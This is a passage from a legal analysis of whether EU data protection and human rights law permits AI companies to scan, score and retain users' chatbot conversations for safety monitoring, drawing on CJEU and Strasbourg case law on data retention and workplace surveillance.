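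The third condition requires a balancing exercise, which the Court usually leaves to national judges because it depends on the facts. The Court mentioned several relevant factors, including the user's reasonable expectations, the scale of the processing, its impact, and whether the user is a child. For personalised advertising, it did the balancing itself and found that Facebook users' rights prevailed, because they could not reasonably expect Meta to use their data this way without consent, even though the service was free. It also observed that Meta monitored a large part, if not almost all, of its users' online activity, which could make them feel that someone was continuously watching their private lives.

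A chatbot user probably expects some checks for abuse. The nurse is less likely to expect her account to carry a risk score for seven years because of one question. Anthropic's published policy mentions the period, but the EDPB's draft does not treat a notice alone as proof of what people expect. An AI company sees less of people's online activity than Facebook does, because it sees only what they type, upload or let its agents see. But people may tell a chatbot things they would never post on Facebook. The result of the balancing test therefore depends largely on how long the company stores the data and who can read them.

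The Court was more sceptical of product improvement. It did not rule this out as a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights given the scale of Meta's processing. A company that trains a classifier on flagged conversations would therefore do better to show that the training serves safety than to rely on a general wish to improve its models.

### Health, religion and other sensitive data

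Legitimate interests may not be enough when a conversation contains sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and several other matters unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests is not on the list. People discuss all of these matters with chatbots. The Court held in *Meta Platforms* that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that point, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

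The nurse's question may fall outside this rule because it concerns no particular patient. A user who describes their own depression before asking the same question has clearly revealed health data. The company could ask for explicit consent, but a person planning a crime could refuse. Another exception covers substantial public interest, but it needs a basis in EU or national law.

A court might apply the rule less strictly to an AI company, as the Court of Justice did for search engines in 2019. The Court held that the prohibition applied to Google's search results only within the limits of Google's role, when somebody asked it to remove a link. Google could not have checked every web page in advance, and an AI company can't know in advance what a user will type. But the company decides whether to keep the text after receiving it, so the comparison is a weaker argument for storing the text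 than for the initial scan.

### Other grounds and the right to object

The GDPR's other grounds are harder to use for safety monitoring. A company can rely on its contract with the user only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the service, and the Court held that it is not enough for the processing to be useful or mentioned in the contract. Saving a chat history at the user's request could meet this standard, but storing a risk score for years probably could not, since the chatbot would answer just as well without it.

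Anthropic also names vital interests as a ground. The Court ruled that Meta's processing could not in principle be necessary to protect anyone's vital interests (*CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, EU Fundamental Rights Agency, 2023). A company might still use this ground in a specific emergency, such as when a user describes having just overdosed, but could hardly use it to store everyone's conversations in case an emergency occurs.

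When a company relies on legitimate interests, users also have a right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR. The nurse could object that her work requires her to ask about lethal doses. The company would then have to stop using the flagged question and its score unless it showed compelling grounds that override her interests or needed the data for a legal claim. A telephone customer has no such right when a law requires the operator to store their records.

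### The state's duty to protect people from private monitoring

Under Article 8 of the Convention, a state must refrain from spying on people and protect them from spying by others. The Strasbourg Court has developed the second duty mainly in disputes between employees and employers.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private company asked a sales engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. It recorded his messages for about a week. When he denied using the account privately, the company produced 45 pages of messages to his brother and fiancée, and later dismissed him. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. He brought a complaint against Romania, and the Strasbourg Court found by eleven votes to six that the national courts had failed to protect his privacy.

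The Court listed what national judges should consider in such cases. They should ask whether the employer gave clear notice before monitoring began, how much it monitored and for how long, and how many people saw the results. They should ask whether it had legitimate reasons, which must be stronger for reading the content of messages than for recording that they were sent, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. They should also consider the consequences for the employee and the safeguards against abuse. The Romanian courts had not established whether Bărbulescu knew that his employer might read the content of his messages, or whether the employer could have achieved its aims without reading it.

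The Strasbourg Court applied the same factors in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019) but reached a different result. A supermarket near Barcelona had found more than €80,000 missing over five months. Its manager installed visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones over the tills, and told the staff only about the visible ones. After ten days the footage showed several employees stealing or helping others to steal, and the supermarket dismissed them. The Court held by fourteen votes to three that there was no violation, despite the lack of notice about the hidden cameras. It gave weight to the reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, the size of the losses, the short period and the small number of people who viewed the footage. It also warned that the slightest suspicion of theft would not be enough to justify hidden cameras.

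AI companies have a stronger case on notice than the supermarket in *López Ribalda*, because they state in their policies that they check conversations for abuse. Their case is weaker on suspicion, because the manager already had evidence of theft when he installed the cameras, whereas a classifier scores every conversation before there is any evidence against the user. If a company kept only reliably flagged conversations, its position would be closer to the supermarket's and these factors would favour it more.

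The analogy is limited because a user can close an account more easily than an employee can leave a job to avoid monitoring. Governments also have considerable freedom to choose how to protect people from one another, and the Convention obliges them to protect life as well as privacy. If a French court rejected the nurse's case after considering the relevant factors, the Strasbourg court would need strong reasons to disagree. But if the French court relied only on her acceptance of the terms of use, she could argue that it had made the same kind of mistake as the Romanian judges.

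### Charter rights between private parties

A few Charter rights apply directly in disputes between private parties. In *Egenberger* (2018), a German woman with no religious affiliation applied for a job with a Protestant charity that required church membership, and did not get an interview. The Court of Justice held that she could rely directly on the Charter's prohibition of religious discrimination, and that a national court must set aside any national rule that conflicts with it. In *Bauer* (2018), the Court held that the widow of a man who had worked for a private employer could claim payment for his unused holiday directly under the Charter. It explained that Article 51 names EU bodies and member states but does not systematically exclude duties for private parties.

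Whether a Charter right binds a private party directly depends on whether it is mandatory and needs no further law to give it content, as was true of the rights in *Egenberger* and *Bauer*. In an earlier case, *Association de médiation sociale* (2014), the Court refused to give workers' right to information and consultation this effect because the Charter leaves the details of that right to other laws.

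There are arguments for and against applying Article 8 of the Charter directly to a private company. The article is unusually specific, since it requires fair processing for specified purposes and gives people a right to see and correct their data. But it also allows processing on any "legitimate basis laid down by law", so legislation has to supply part of its content. Article 7, on private life, is much more general. Neither *Egenberger* nor *Bauer* settles whether either article binds a company directly.

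The answer would make little practical difference today, since the GDPR already gives the nurse rights against Anthropic or OpenAI, and courts interpret those rights in light of the Charter. Direct effect would matter more if a national law restricted her GDPR rights and a court could not interpret that law compatibly with the Charter. Even then, the court would have to consider the company's Charter rights as well as hers.

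### Laws that require or encourage monitoring

If a law orders a company to monitor its users, the Charter test applies in full to that law. The GDPR lets a company process data to comply with a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU or national law, meets an objective of public interest and is proportionate to it. Whether these rules apply to an AI company that stores conversations depends on whether any law requires it to store them.

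The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to keep conversations. It imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, these providers must test their models, assess and reduce serious risks, track serious incidents and report them to the authorities, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. To fulfil these duties, a company may well need some records of how people use its model. But Article 55 does not mention storing conversations or linking them to named users, and the Act leaves the GDPR's rules in place. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lists several ways to monitor a model after release, including user feedback, reporting channels and privacy-preserving logging.

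*Meta Platforms* suggests that such general duties are not enough. The Court told the German judges to find out whether Meta had a legal obligation to collect and store data preventively to answer requests from the authorities. An obligation to reduce risk is less specific. It supports a company's claim to a legitimate interest in safety monitoring, but the company would still have to show that it needs each category of data.

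Informal encouragement by a government is harder to classify. In *M.M. v. the Netherlands* (2003), police suggested that a woman record telephone calls from her husband's lawyer and connected the recorder for her. The Strasbourg Court treated this as state interference because the police had made a crucial contribution. If officials told an AI company which users to watch, its monitoring could also count as state action. General statements by ministers that companies should do more about misuse would probably not be enough.

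### Confidential communications and chatbots

The ePrivacy Directive, an EU law from 2002, protects the confidentiality of electronic communications more strictly than the GDPR does. With limited exceptions, member states must prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise monitoring communications without the users' consent. A messaging service therefore can't read messages merely because it has a legitimate interest in them. The EU had to pass a temporary exemption before such services could voluntarily scan messages for child sexual abuse.

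Since December 2020 the rule has covered messaging services such as WhatsApp as well as telephone companies. EU telecommunications law defines such a service as one that lets a limited number of people exchange information directly and choose who receives it. An ordinary chatbot doesn't fit this definition well. The nurse sends her question to the provider's own system, which answers it, so the provider is more like the recipient of a message than a carrier delivering it to someone else.

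The directive's confidentiality rule probably does not cover a private conversation between one user and a chatbot, though the Court of Justice has not decided the point. The recitals to the telecommunications law say that communications with a company can count if a human being takes part on at least one side, so someone could argue that the nurse is communicating with OpenAI or Anthropic through the chatbot. But the company would then be a party to the conversation, and a rule against outsiders listening in does not obviously stop it from keeping what it received.

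The answer changes when people use an AI product to talk to each other. An app that lets several people write in the same chat carries messages between them. An assistant built into an email service may also handle messages from people who never chose to use the assistant. A provider can't safely assume that legitimate interests is enough for these features.

Article 5(3) of the directive applies to chatbot companies regardless. It generally requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads information from it, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. A company that reads identifiers from a phone or browser to recognise banned users therefore has to comply with this rule as well as the GDPR.

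### A public body with a similar tool

The European Commission runs an AI service, GPT@EC, for staff of the EU institutions. The Charter binds the Commission directly. The Commission also can't rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis, because the data protection regulation for EU institutions doesn't include that ground. The EDPS, whose staff use GPT@EC, names a task in the public interest as the legal basis in its data protection notice.

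GPT@EC checks every prompt and answer for abusive or harmful content with a program called the AI Safety Scanner. The scanner works "on-the-fly" and keeps nothing for that purpose. The Commission has switched off abuse monitoring by the outside companies that host some of the models, and these companies store neither prompts nor answers. Users can delete their chat history at any time, and that history never includes chats marked as sensitive.

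The Commission keeps a separate record for audits, so this example does not prove that safety scanning can work without storage. For every exchange, it logs the user's ID, email address and IP address, the model, the prompt, the answer and the scanner's result. It encrypts the chat details so that nobody, including system administrators, can read them in plain text. It keeps the log for one year, much longer than the 30 days for which OpenAI generally keeps its API abuse logs. The notice allows further use of log files in investigations of security incidents, but does not explain how an investigator would get access to encrypted chats.

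GPT@EC is also an easier case for monitoring than a public chatbot. Its users are identified employees who may use it only for work and whose employer can discipline them, while a consumer service deals with strangers who may open several accounts. The useful comparison is therefore with how the Commission designed the system, separating the scan from the log and using encryption to restrict access to the log. A private company that left its logs readable would have to explain why it couldn't do the same.

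### How strict the test should be

The argument for a looser standard starts from the differences between a company and a state. Users choose a chatbot, agree to its terms and can leave. A company can close an account, but it can't arrest anyone or search their home. Article 16 of the Charter also recognises the freedom to conduct a business, so a court has to consider the company's own right, whereas a government has no comparable right to monitor its citizens. People also don't expect private businesses to need specific legislation before monitoring for wrongdoing, as when a shop watches for thieves.

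A company may also claim to protect the public. AIG objected that the EDPB's draft was notably stricter about wider public interests than the UK's data protection authority was. If an AI company prevents a poisoning, it seems odd to discount that benefit because the company is not the police.

Supporters of an equal standard can argue that a monitoring rule at a large AI company can affect more people than a law in a small country, and that users who dislike the rule may find much the same one at another company. The Court held in *Meta Platforms* that a company's dominant position does not by itself make users' consent invalid, but is an important factor in deciding whether they gave it freely. Clifford Chance's *ECJ in Facebook Ruling Clarifies Interplay Between EU Competition Law and Data* (2023) concludes that the same reasoning would appear to apply to other dominant online services.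 A nurse whose hospital requires a particular chatbot has even less choice than a Facebook user.

The state may also obtain what a company has stored. Like telephone companies, AI companies can't arrest people, but their records can help the police do so. Data collected to enforce a company's rules can later become evidence against a user, although the company didn't collect it for that purpose.

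The case for a looser standard for companies is weak at the necessity step, because keeping unneeded data intrudes on the user no less when a company does it than when a state does. *Meta Platforms* supports this view by requiring strict necessity, and the EDPS's toolkit applies the same standard to the commercial sector. The company's lack of coercive power matters more in the final weighing, because losing an account is less serious than facing a criminal investigation. That difference shrinks if the company regularly passes conversations to the authorities.

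### The proposed changes to the GDPR

EU lawmakers may soon add a provision on AI to the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One of them, Article 88c, would have expressly allowed companies to rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The proposal included an unconditional right to object, according to William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025). In a joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) called the new provision unnecessary because companies could already rely on legitimate interests for AI in some cases under Opinion 28/2024.

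The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate legislation, first rejected the provision and later restored it. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported on a draft of 15 April 2026 that left it out. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) still defended its earlier recommendation to adopt the provision. The position the governments agreed on 21 October, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), contains a version of the provision as Article 88bis.

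The Council's text is only a negotiating position. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and that final negotiations can begin only then. Rudl also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text.

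Commentators disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it as confirming a legal ground that companies already use. On this reading, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of users, and users could object to AI processing whatever its legal ground. The group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would automatically presume that an AI company's interest prevails, and that the article's safeguards repeat duties that apply anyway.

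For safety monitoring, these readings differ on the last step of the legitimate interests test. Detecting abuse already counts as a legitimate interest, so the new article would add little on that point. If Cornelißen is right, a company would still have to show why it needs a seven-year risk score and why the nurse's rights do not outweigh that need. If noyb is right, the nurse would start at a disadvantage when her rights are weighed against the company's interest.

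Other parts of the Council's text could also affect AI companies:

- Sensitive data could remain in training data only incidentally. Cornelißen explains that a company which found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This would help with training more than with the storage of flagged conversations.
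- The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, as White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports. A new Article 25a would treat pseudonymised data as non-personal for a third party who cannot identify the people concerned. Contractors who review chats on an AI company's behalf would stay under the GDPR, according to Cornelißen.
- The ePrivacy Directive would no longer require consent to read information from a device for the technical security of the service. That could make it easier to recognise devices linked to earlier abuse, although the GDPR would still limit what a company does with the data afterwards.

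If Article 88bis becomes law, the Charter will apply to it directly, because the EU legislature, unlike an AI company, clearly falls under Article 51. The nurse could then ask a national court to refer a question about the article to the Court of Justice, which would either interpret the article so that it still requires a real weighing of her rights or decide whether it passes the proportionality test.

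## Court rulings on keeping everyone's communications data

Since 2014 the Court of Justice has ruled repeatedly on laws that make telephone and internet companies keep records about all their customers. These rulings contain its most detailed reasoning on when storing data about everyone is strictly necessary, so a judge assessing an AI company's stored conversations would probably start with them. The Court at first banned such storage almost completely, but how much it allows now depends on the kind of data and the reason for keeping it.

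Most of the cases concern exceptions to the ePrivacy Directive's confidentiality rule, which also covers traffic data. Article 15(1) of the directive lets member states make them for a closed list of aims, including national security, fighting crime and action against unauthorised use of the communications system. The Court reads these exceptions narrowly and in light of the Charter. None of the laws in these cases required companies to keep the content of communications, which is what an AI company stores.

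### The ban on storing everyone's records

The dispute began with a 2006 EU directive that required telephone and internet companies to store records of who had contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, so that the police could use them to investigate serious crime. Each member state chose a storage period between six months and two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court declared the directive invalid. It accepted that the aim was important and that the records could help, but found that the directive covered practically everyone, including people without even a remote link to serious crime. It also found that the directive gave no objective criteria for police access or for choosing the storage period.

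The ruling removed the EU directive but left national laws in place. Within a day, the Swedish operator Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop storing the data, but the regulator ordered it to continue. Swedish law required six months' storage. In the United Kingdom, the politician Tom Watson and others challenged a law that let the government require storage for up to 12 months. The Court decided both cases in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016). It held that a member state may not make companies keep all traffic and location data of all users to fight crime, even serious crime. A state may require targeted retention, limited to people, places or periods chosen by objective criteria.

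Several governments replied that terrorism needed different rules. *La Quadrature du Net I* (2020) concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to store communications data for a year, partly for the intelligence services. The Court kept its ban on storing everyone's data to fight crime but made an exception for national security. A government may order companies to store everyone's traffic and location data if the country faces a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable. The order must be temporary, but the government can renew it while the threat lasts. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order.

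Governments can usually find grounds to renew an order under this exception, because a threat of terrorism rarely disappears. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, write that France and Denmark have in practice made this storage permanent. Berthélémy works for EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, and Lund for IT-Pol Denmark, a group with similar aims.

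### Ten weeks and four weeks

Germany tried to pass the test with a much milder law. Companies had to keep most traffic data for ten weeks and mobile phone locations for four. The law excluded content, websites visited and email data, and it exempted calls to certain counselling helplines. Companies had to encrypt the records and keep them apart from their ordinary systems. Each access required two authorised people, and the company had to log it. The police needed a judge's permission and could generally use the data only for particularly serious crimes or specific dangers.

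Two companies, SpaceNet and Telekom Deutschland, challenged the duty to store the data. In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022), usually called *SpaceNet*, the Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow it.

Even with its exemptions, the law covered nearly the whole population, so the German government could not call it targeted. Only 1,300 organisations were on the register of exempt helplines, and companies still had to keep the records of lawyers, doctors and journalists. The law also exempted email data, but these were a very small part of the total.

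The short storage periods did not justify the law either. The Court accepted that they were much shorter than in its earlier cases and that length is a relevant factor. But a few weeks of call and location records can still show where someone lives, whom they meet and what they do each day. Nobody can know how much a particular person's records reveal until someone looks at them, after the company has already stored them. The Court therefore judges the seriousness of storage by the risk that generally comes with that category of data, whatever a given customer's records turn out to show.

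The German safeguards failed for a different reason. Storage and access are separate interferences, and each needs its own justification. Strict rules on who may open the records can justify access, but they cannot justify storing the records. Much of AI companies' defence of storing conversations concerns access. Anthropic's rule that only approved reviewers can open stored chats, with each access logged, resembles the German safeguards. It would help the company justify reading a flagged chat, but on the Court's reasoning it would not by itself show that the company needed to store all the others.

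Governments also argued that only blanket retention works, since nobody knows in advance whose records an investigator will need. The Court answered that criminal investigations depend on all the available methods together, and that the difficulty of defining a targeted measure does not justify storing everything. This answer is incomplete, because for some crimes the only lead may be an old record that a targeted measure did not capture. The Court accepted that loss to protect everyone else's privacy, but made an exception for IP addresses.

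### Which aims justify which data

By 2022 the Court had ranked both the aims and the types of data by importance. National security ranks above fighting serious crime, which ranks above fighting crime in general. Keeping more revealing data requires a more important aim. The table shows the scale as *SpaceNet* set it out, with the Court's 2024 change for IP addresses.

| Data the state makes companies keep | National security | Serious crime and serious threats to public security | Crime in general |
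|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | Yes, during a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable, for a limited time and with independent review | No | No |
| Traffic and location data of targeted people or places | Yes, for a limited time | Yes, on objective and non-discriminatory criteria and for a limited time | No |
| Everyone's IP addresses at the source of a connection | Yes, for a limited time | Yes, for a limited time | Since 2024, if a watertight separation keeps them apart from other data |
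| Everyone's civil identity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Existing traffic and location data, frozen by an official order | Yes, for a specified time | Yes, for a specified time | No |

The rules are relatively lenient for civil identity data, such as a customer's name and address, because these details reveal little about how someone lives. A state may require shops to check the identity of everyone who buys a prepaid SIM card. An IP address, the number that an internet provider assigns to a connection, can reveal more, because anyone who tracks it across websites can reconstruct a person's online activity. But it may also be the only way to identify who committed a crime online, such as sharing images of child abuse. The Court therefore allowed states to store everyone's IP addresses to fight serious crime, although it considered this a serious interference.

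Targeted retention can cover people who are not suspected of a crime. A state can select people under investigation, or people with convictions for serious crime and a high risk of reoffending. It can also select places, such as airports, stations or areas with a high rate of serious crime, and keep the data of everyone who uses a phone there. The selection criteria must establish at least an indirect link to serious crime, and they must not reintroduce general retention in another form. However, Belgium's present law selects areas by criteria that, according to Berthélémy and Lund, cover almost the entire country.

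The last row of the table covers the "quick freeze". Companies already keep some traffic data for purposes such as billing, and normally delete it after a while. When the authorities learn of a serious crime, they can order a company to preserve the data it still has. The order can cover data about suspects, a victim and the victim's contacts.

A state can use stored communications data for a new aim only if that aim ranks higher than the one that justified the storage. Denmark argued that if companies already held everyone's records because of a threat to national security, the police should be able to use them against serious crime. The Court rejected this because it would let the police benefit from storage they could not have required for their own purposes.

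The ranking in *SpaceNet* doesn't clearly cover most of the safety monitoring AI companies do. Preventing a poisoning would count as fighting serious crime, but removing a spammer would not. Article 15(1) also lists preventing "unauthorised use" of a communications system, which is the closest aim to keeping abusers off a company's own service, but the ranking doesn't mention it.

### Watertight separation

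In France, a public agency known as Hadopi sent warnings to people who shared films and music illegally. Organisations working for the copyright holders collected the IP addresses of computers that offered the files, and Hadopi obtained the matching names from internet providers. It could refer repeat infringers to the prosecutor. Most illegal downloading is not serious crime, so under the 2020 and 2022 rulings it could not justify storing everyone's IP addresses. Four associations, including the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, asked France's highest administrative court to annul the decree behind the system.

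The Court of Justice, with all its judges sitting, accepted the French system on several conditions in the *Judgment of the Court (Full Court) of 30 April 2024* (2024), usually called *La Quadrature du Net II*. The main condition is that internet providers must store the data in a way that rules out precise conclusions about anyone's private life. A state can achieve this by requiring "a genuinely watertight separation" of civil identity, IP addresses, and other traffic and location data, so that the provider cannot combine these categories while it stores them. The Court set no maximum storage period, and required only that storage last no longer than strictly necessary.

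A provider could comply by keeping its customer list in one system, its record of assigned IP addresses in another and its location data in a third. When the agency asks who used a certain address at a certain time, a controlled technical process finds that one match and keeps the rest of the data separate. An independent authority must regularly check that the separation works.

The Court accepted this because it had always objected to storing IP addresses on the ground that they could be used to build profiles of people. An address used only to look up a name shows who paid for a connection at a particular moment. It becomes revealing when someone can link it to the websites visited from it or to the person's movements. If the system makes such links impossible, the Court no longer treats the storage as a serious interference, and an ordinary offence can justify it. The Court also feared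 that many online offences would otherwise go unpunished because investigators had no other way to identify the offender.

The Court then limited what the agency could do with the names. Officials may use an IP address only to identify its holder, and may not track that person's activity online. If the person infringes again after earlier warnings, a court or an independent body must review the case before an official can link the name to a file showing which works the person shared. That review cannot be fully automated. The titles of a few films may suggest someone's politics or sexuality, and the Court considered that linking them to a name could allow precise conclusions about that person's private life.

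La Quadrature du Net, which lost the case, called the judgment a major U-turn, and its *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) objects that the Court now allows mass, automated access to IP addresses "for petty purposes" and without prior review by a judge. *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases*, in the legal journal eucrim, describes only a partial departure from the strict approach. That description fits the reasoning better, since the Court kept the rule that a serious interference needs a serious aim. But the campaigners are right about the practical effect, because a state can now require storage of everyone's IP addresses to pursue minor offences, as long as it prescribes the right technical design.

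Separation also has a practical weakness, because the same provider controls all the separate systems and must be able to connect them when it receives a request. The protection therefore depends on software and inspections, whereas data that a company never stored cannot leak or be reused for a new purpose.

### Belgium's rules on fraud and misuse

*Académie Fiscale*, which is still pending before the Court of Justice, is the closest of these cases to safety monitoring by AI companies because it involves companies storing data largely for their own protective purposes. Belgium's Constitutional Court had annulled two earlier data retention laws after the rulings of 2014 and 2020. Parliament passed a third in July 2022, which French- and German-speaking lawyers' associations, the tax association Académie Fiscale, two human rights leagues and others challenged. In 2024 the Constitutional Court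 upheld most of the law, including the targeting by area, but referred questions about fraud, misuse and network security to the Court of Justice.

The *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Cour constitutionnelle (Belgium)* (2025) sets out the disputed rules. Telephone and internet operators must keep certain traffic data for four or twelve months, depending on the case, to prevent fraud and misuse of their networks, protect users from harm and identify those responsible. An operator that has identified a specific fraud or malicious use may keep the data for as long as it needs to deal with the incident. To detect fraud and misuse, operators may also store data that the law doesn't list. For network security, they may keep whatever traffic data they "consider necessary" for twelve months. They may use these last two powers without first consulting an independent authority, or even notifying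 it. Similar rules cover location data, but the law does not specify precisely which location data it means.

Like these rules, an AI company's retention policy covers all users, serves to catch the few who misuse the service, allows longer storage once the company has found something, and leaves the company to decide what it needs. The Belgian extension is narrower than some company terms in that it requires an identified case of fraud or misuse. Anthropic reserves the right to keep chats longer without such a condition.

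The Court heard the case on 14 April 2026, and Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 September. An Advocate General is an independent member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges decide. The judges don't have to follow the proposal, but Krempl (2026) notes in *Vorratsdatenspeicherung* that they very often do.

Szpunar concluded that several of the Belgian rules violate EU law, according to the Court's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). He found the law unclear and imprecise, without the safeguards that EU law requires. It lets operators keep a very broad set of traffic and location data without making them separate the categories. It also leaves essential choices to the operators, who can in some circumstances decide which data they need and extend the storage period. Szpunar added that the Belgian court could not keep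 the rules in force temporarily if they were found unlawful.

He rejected the Belgian law but proposed a more permissive general rule. In his view, the reasoning of *La Quadrature du Net II* could extend from IP addresses to all traffic and location data. A state could then make companies store everyone's data for any of the aims in the directive, including fighting ordinary crime. The companies would have to keep the categories of data separate and prevent their combined use throughout the storage period, and could store no more than strictly necessary. If the Court agreed, the first row of the table above would change from a ban with one exception to a conditional permission.

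Irish law firm Matheson's *AG Opinion flags new data retention compliance risks for Irish telecoms* describes this as a shift from what companies keep to how they keep it. The firm says the change could also make some existing laws harder to defend. Irish law requires security measures and restricts access, but does not require companies to separate the categories.

Berthélémy and Lund accept Szpunar's verdict on the Belgian law but criticize the general rule. Szpunar had observed that under the current case law companies must keep several overlapping sets of data, one for each aim, which burdens them and raises the risk of a breach. Berthélémy and Lund reply that the exceptions the Court has added since 2020 cause this complexity, and that the Court could simplify the law by returning to a stricter rule. Governments and the Commission have argued since the first case that fighting crime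 should be able to justify general retention, and the Court has consistently rejected that argument. Berthélémy and Lund are not neutral, since one of the groups challenging the Belgian law is a member of EDRi.

Their objection is hard to dismiss. In *SpaceNet*, the Court judged the seriousness of the interference by the kind of data a company stored, and strong encryption and separate storage systems did not change its assessment. Under Szpunar's rule, a better storage design could make keeping the same data acceptable. But the Court has already allowed this for IP addresses, so it can't reject his proposal simply because it relies on technology. It would need a reason to treat IP addresses differently, and the best one available is that an IP address may be the only way to identify an online offender, which is rarely true of months of location data.

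Szpunar's condition may also allow less than it appears to. An operator often has to compare numbers, times and places to discover that someone is misusing a telephone network. If the operator must prevent any combined use of these data for the whole storage period, it can store them lawfully but will struggle to use them for the purpose that justified the storage. A looser separation would make the data more useful but weaken the privacy protection.

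The Court had not yet ruled when Berthélémy and Lund published their criticism on 20 November 2026, urging the judges not to follow the opinion. The opinion matters beyond Belgium because the Commission has been working on new EU data retention rules. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* reported in April 2025 that a proposal was expected in 2026.

### The storage of content

The Luxembourg cases all concern data about communications, but the Strasbourg Court's case *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) also concerned their content. Russian law required listed internet services to keep the content of all messages for six months and the related traffic data for a year. The services also had to give the security services whatever was needed to decrypt the messages. In 2017 the Russian security service ordered Telegram, a messaging app, to help decrypt the messages of certain users suspected of terrorism.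 Telegram refused, saying it could not do this for its end-to-end encrypted chats, which only the participants can read, without weakening the encryption for everyone.

Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user who was not one of the suspects, challenged the order. He did not have to show that anyone had read his messages, because the Strasbourg Court treated the compulsory storage itself as an interference with his private life and correspondence. It called this interference exceptionally wide-ranging and serious, because the law covered everyone's messages without any limit by person, place or suspicion. The law also gave too little protection against abuse, since the security services could access stored messages without showing the company a court's authorisation. The court also found that requiring weaker encryption for all users was disproportionate to the aim of investigating a few. It found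 a violation of Article 8 of the Convention.

The judgment supports the view that storing everyone's messages is very intrusive, but it does not set a general rule against it. The court might have ruled differently on a law that required storage under strict judicial control and left encryption alone. Russia also imposed the storage on both companies and users, whereas an AI company decides for itself what to keep and usually lets its customers delete their visible history.

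The EU Court of Justice's distinction between content and traffic data matters for the essence of privacy, as *Schrems I* showed, but it has become smaller under the necessity test. In *SpaceNet*, the Court held that a profile built from traffic data is "no less sensitive" than the content of communications. The Court narrowed the gap by treating traffic data more strictly, and nothing in its reasoning suggests that content deserves less protection than before.

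### From telephone records to chatbot conversations

The Court's rule that storage must remain the exception comes largely from the ePrivacy Directive's confidentiality rule, which probably does not cover a private conversation with a chatbot. A judge therefore could not simply extend the "no" in the table's first row to OpenAI or Anthropic, and would have to apply the GDPR's legitimate interests test.

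The Court's reasons for treating storage as serious transfer more easily, because they rest on Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter, which also guide the interpretation of the GDPR. Under *SpaceNet*, a court would look at the risk posed by the category as a whole, even if Anthropic argued that most stored chats are harmless requests for recipes or computer code. People also use chatbots to discuss illness, debt and their marriages. A single question, such as the Lyon nurse's question about painkillers, may reveal less than ten weeks of her phone's movements, but months of her conversations could reveal her fears or plans as well as where she has been.

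The Court also gives weight to how storage affects free expression, which Article 11 of the Charter protects. People who know that a company records whom they call may decide not to call. Similarly, a nurse who knows that a chatbot could keep her question about lethal doses on file might not ask it, and a patient might be worse off. Storage itself causes this harm, since it affects even people whose conversations no reviewer will ever open.

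The rulings are less helpful on how long data may be stored. Germany's four-week period for location data is slightly shorter than the 30 days for which OpenAI and Anthropic keep many conversations after deletion or use. This comparison does not establish that 30 days is unlawful, because Germany required companies to store data they would otherwise have had to erase, and did so for the benefit of the police. Still, a company could not assume that storage is harmless because it lasts only a few weeks.

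Storing different kinds of data separately is the most promising idea for AI companies, but also the hardest to apply. It works for telephone records because each item fits in a labelled field. A conversation mixes everything in free text, so a nurse who mentions her ward and hospital may be identifiable even if the company stores her name elsewhere. The Court requires storage arrangements that *rule out* precise conclusions about private life, but someone who reads a long conversation about a divorce can draw such conclusions from the text alone.

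It would still help to store conversations separately from account details. A company could label conversations with random codes and keep the list linking codes to accounts in a different system run by different staff. Engineers studying the model's mistakes would rarely need the list, but a team looking for repeat offenders often would. The company could keep the two separate until a reviewer confirms a serious breach. This would probably make the interference less serious, though still more serious than the Court considered the storage of IP addresses in the French case.

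*La Quadrature du Net II* gives some idea of how a court might regard an AI company linking a flagged conversation to a named account. The Court required independent review before officials could, after repeated infringements, link a person's name to the titles of the works they had shared. A flagged conversation usually reveals far more about someone than a list of films. The requirement does not apply directly to an AI company, which isn't a public authority and cannot prosecute anyone. But if the company's software automatically attaches a score and a stored text to a named account, with no human check, it takes a step that the Court considered sensitive even for film titles.

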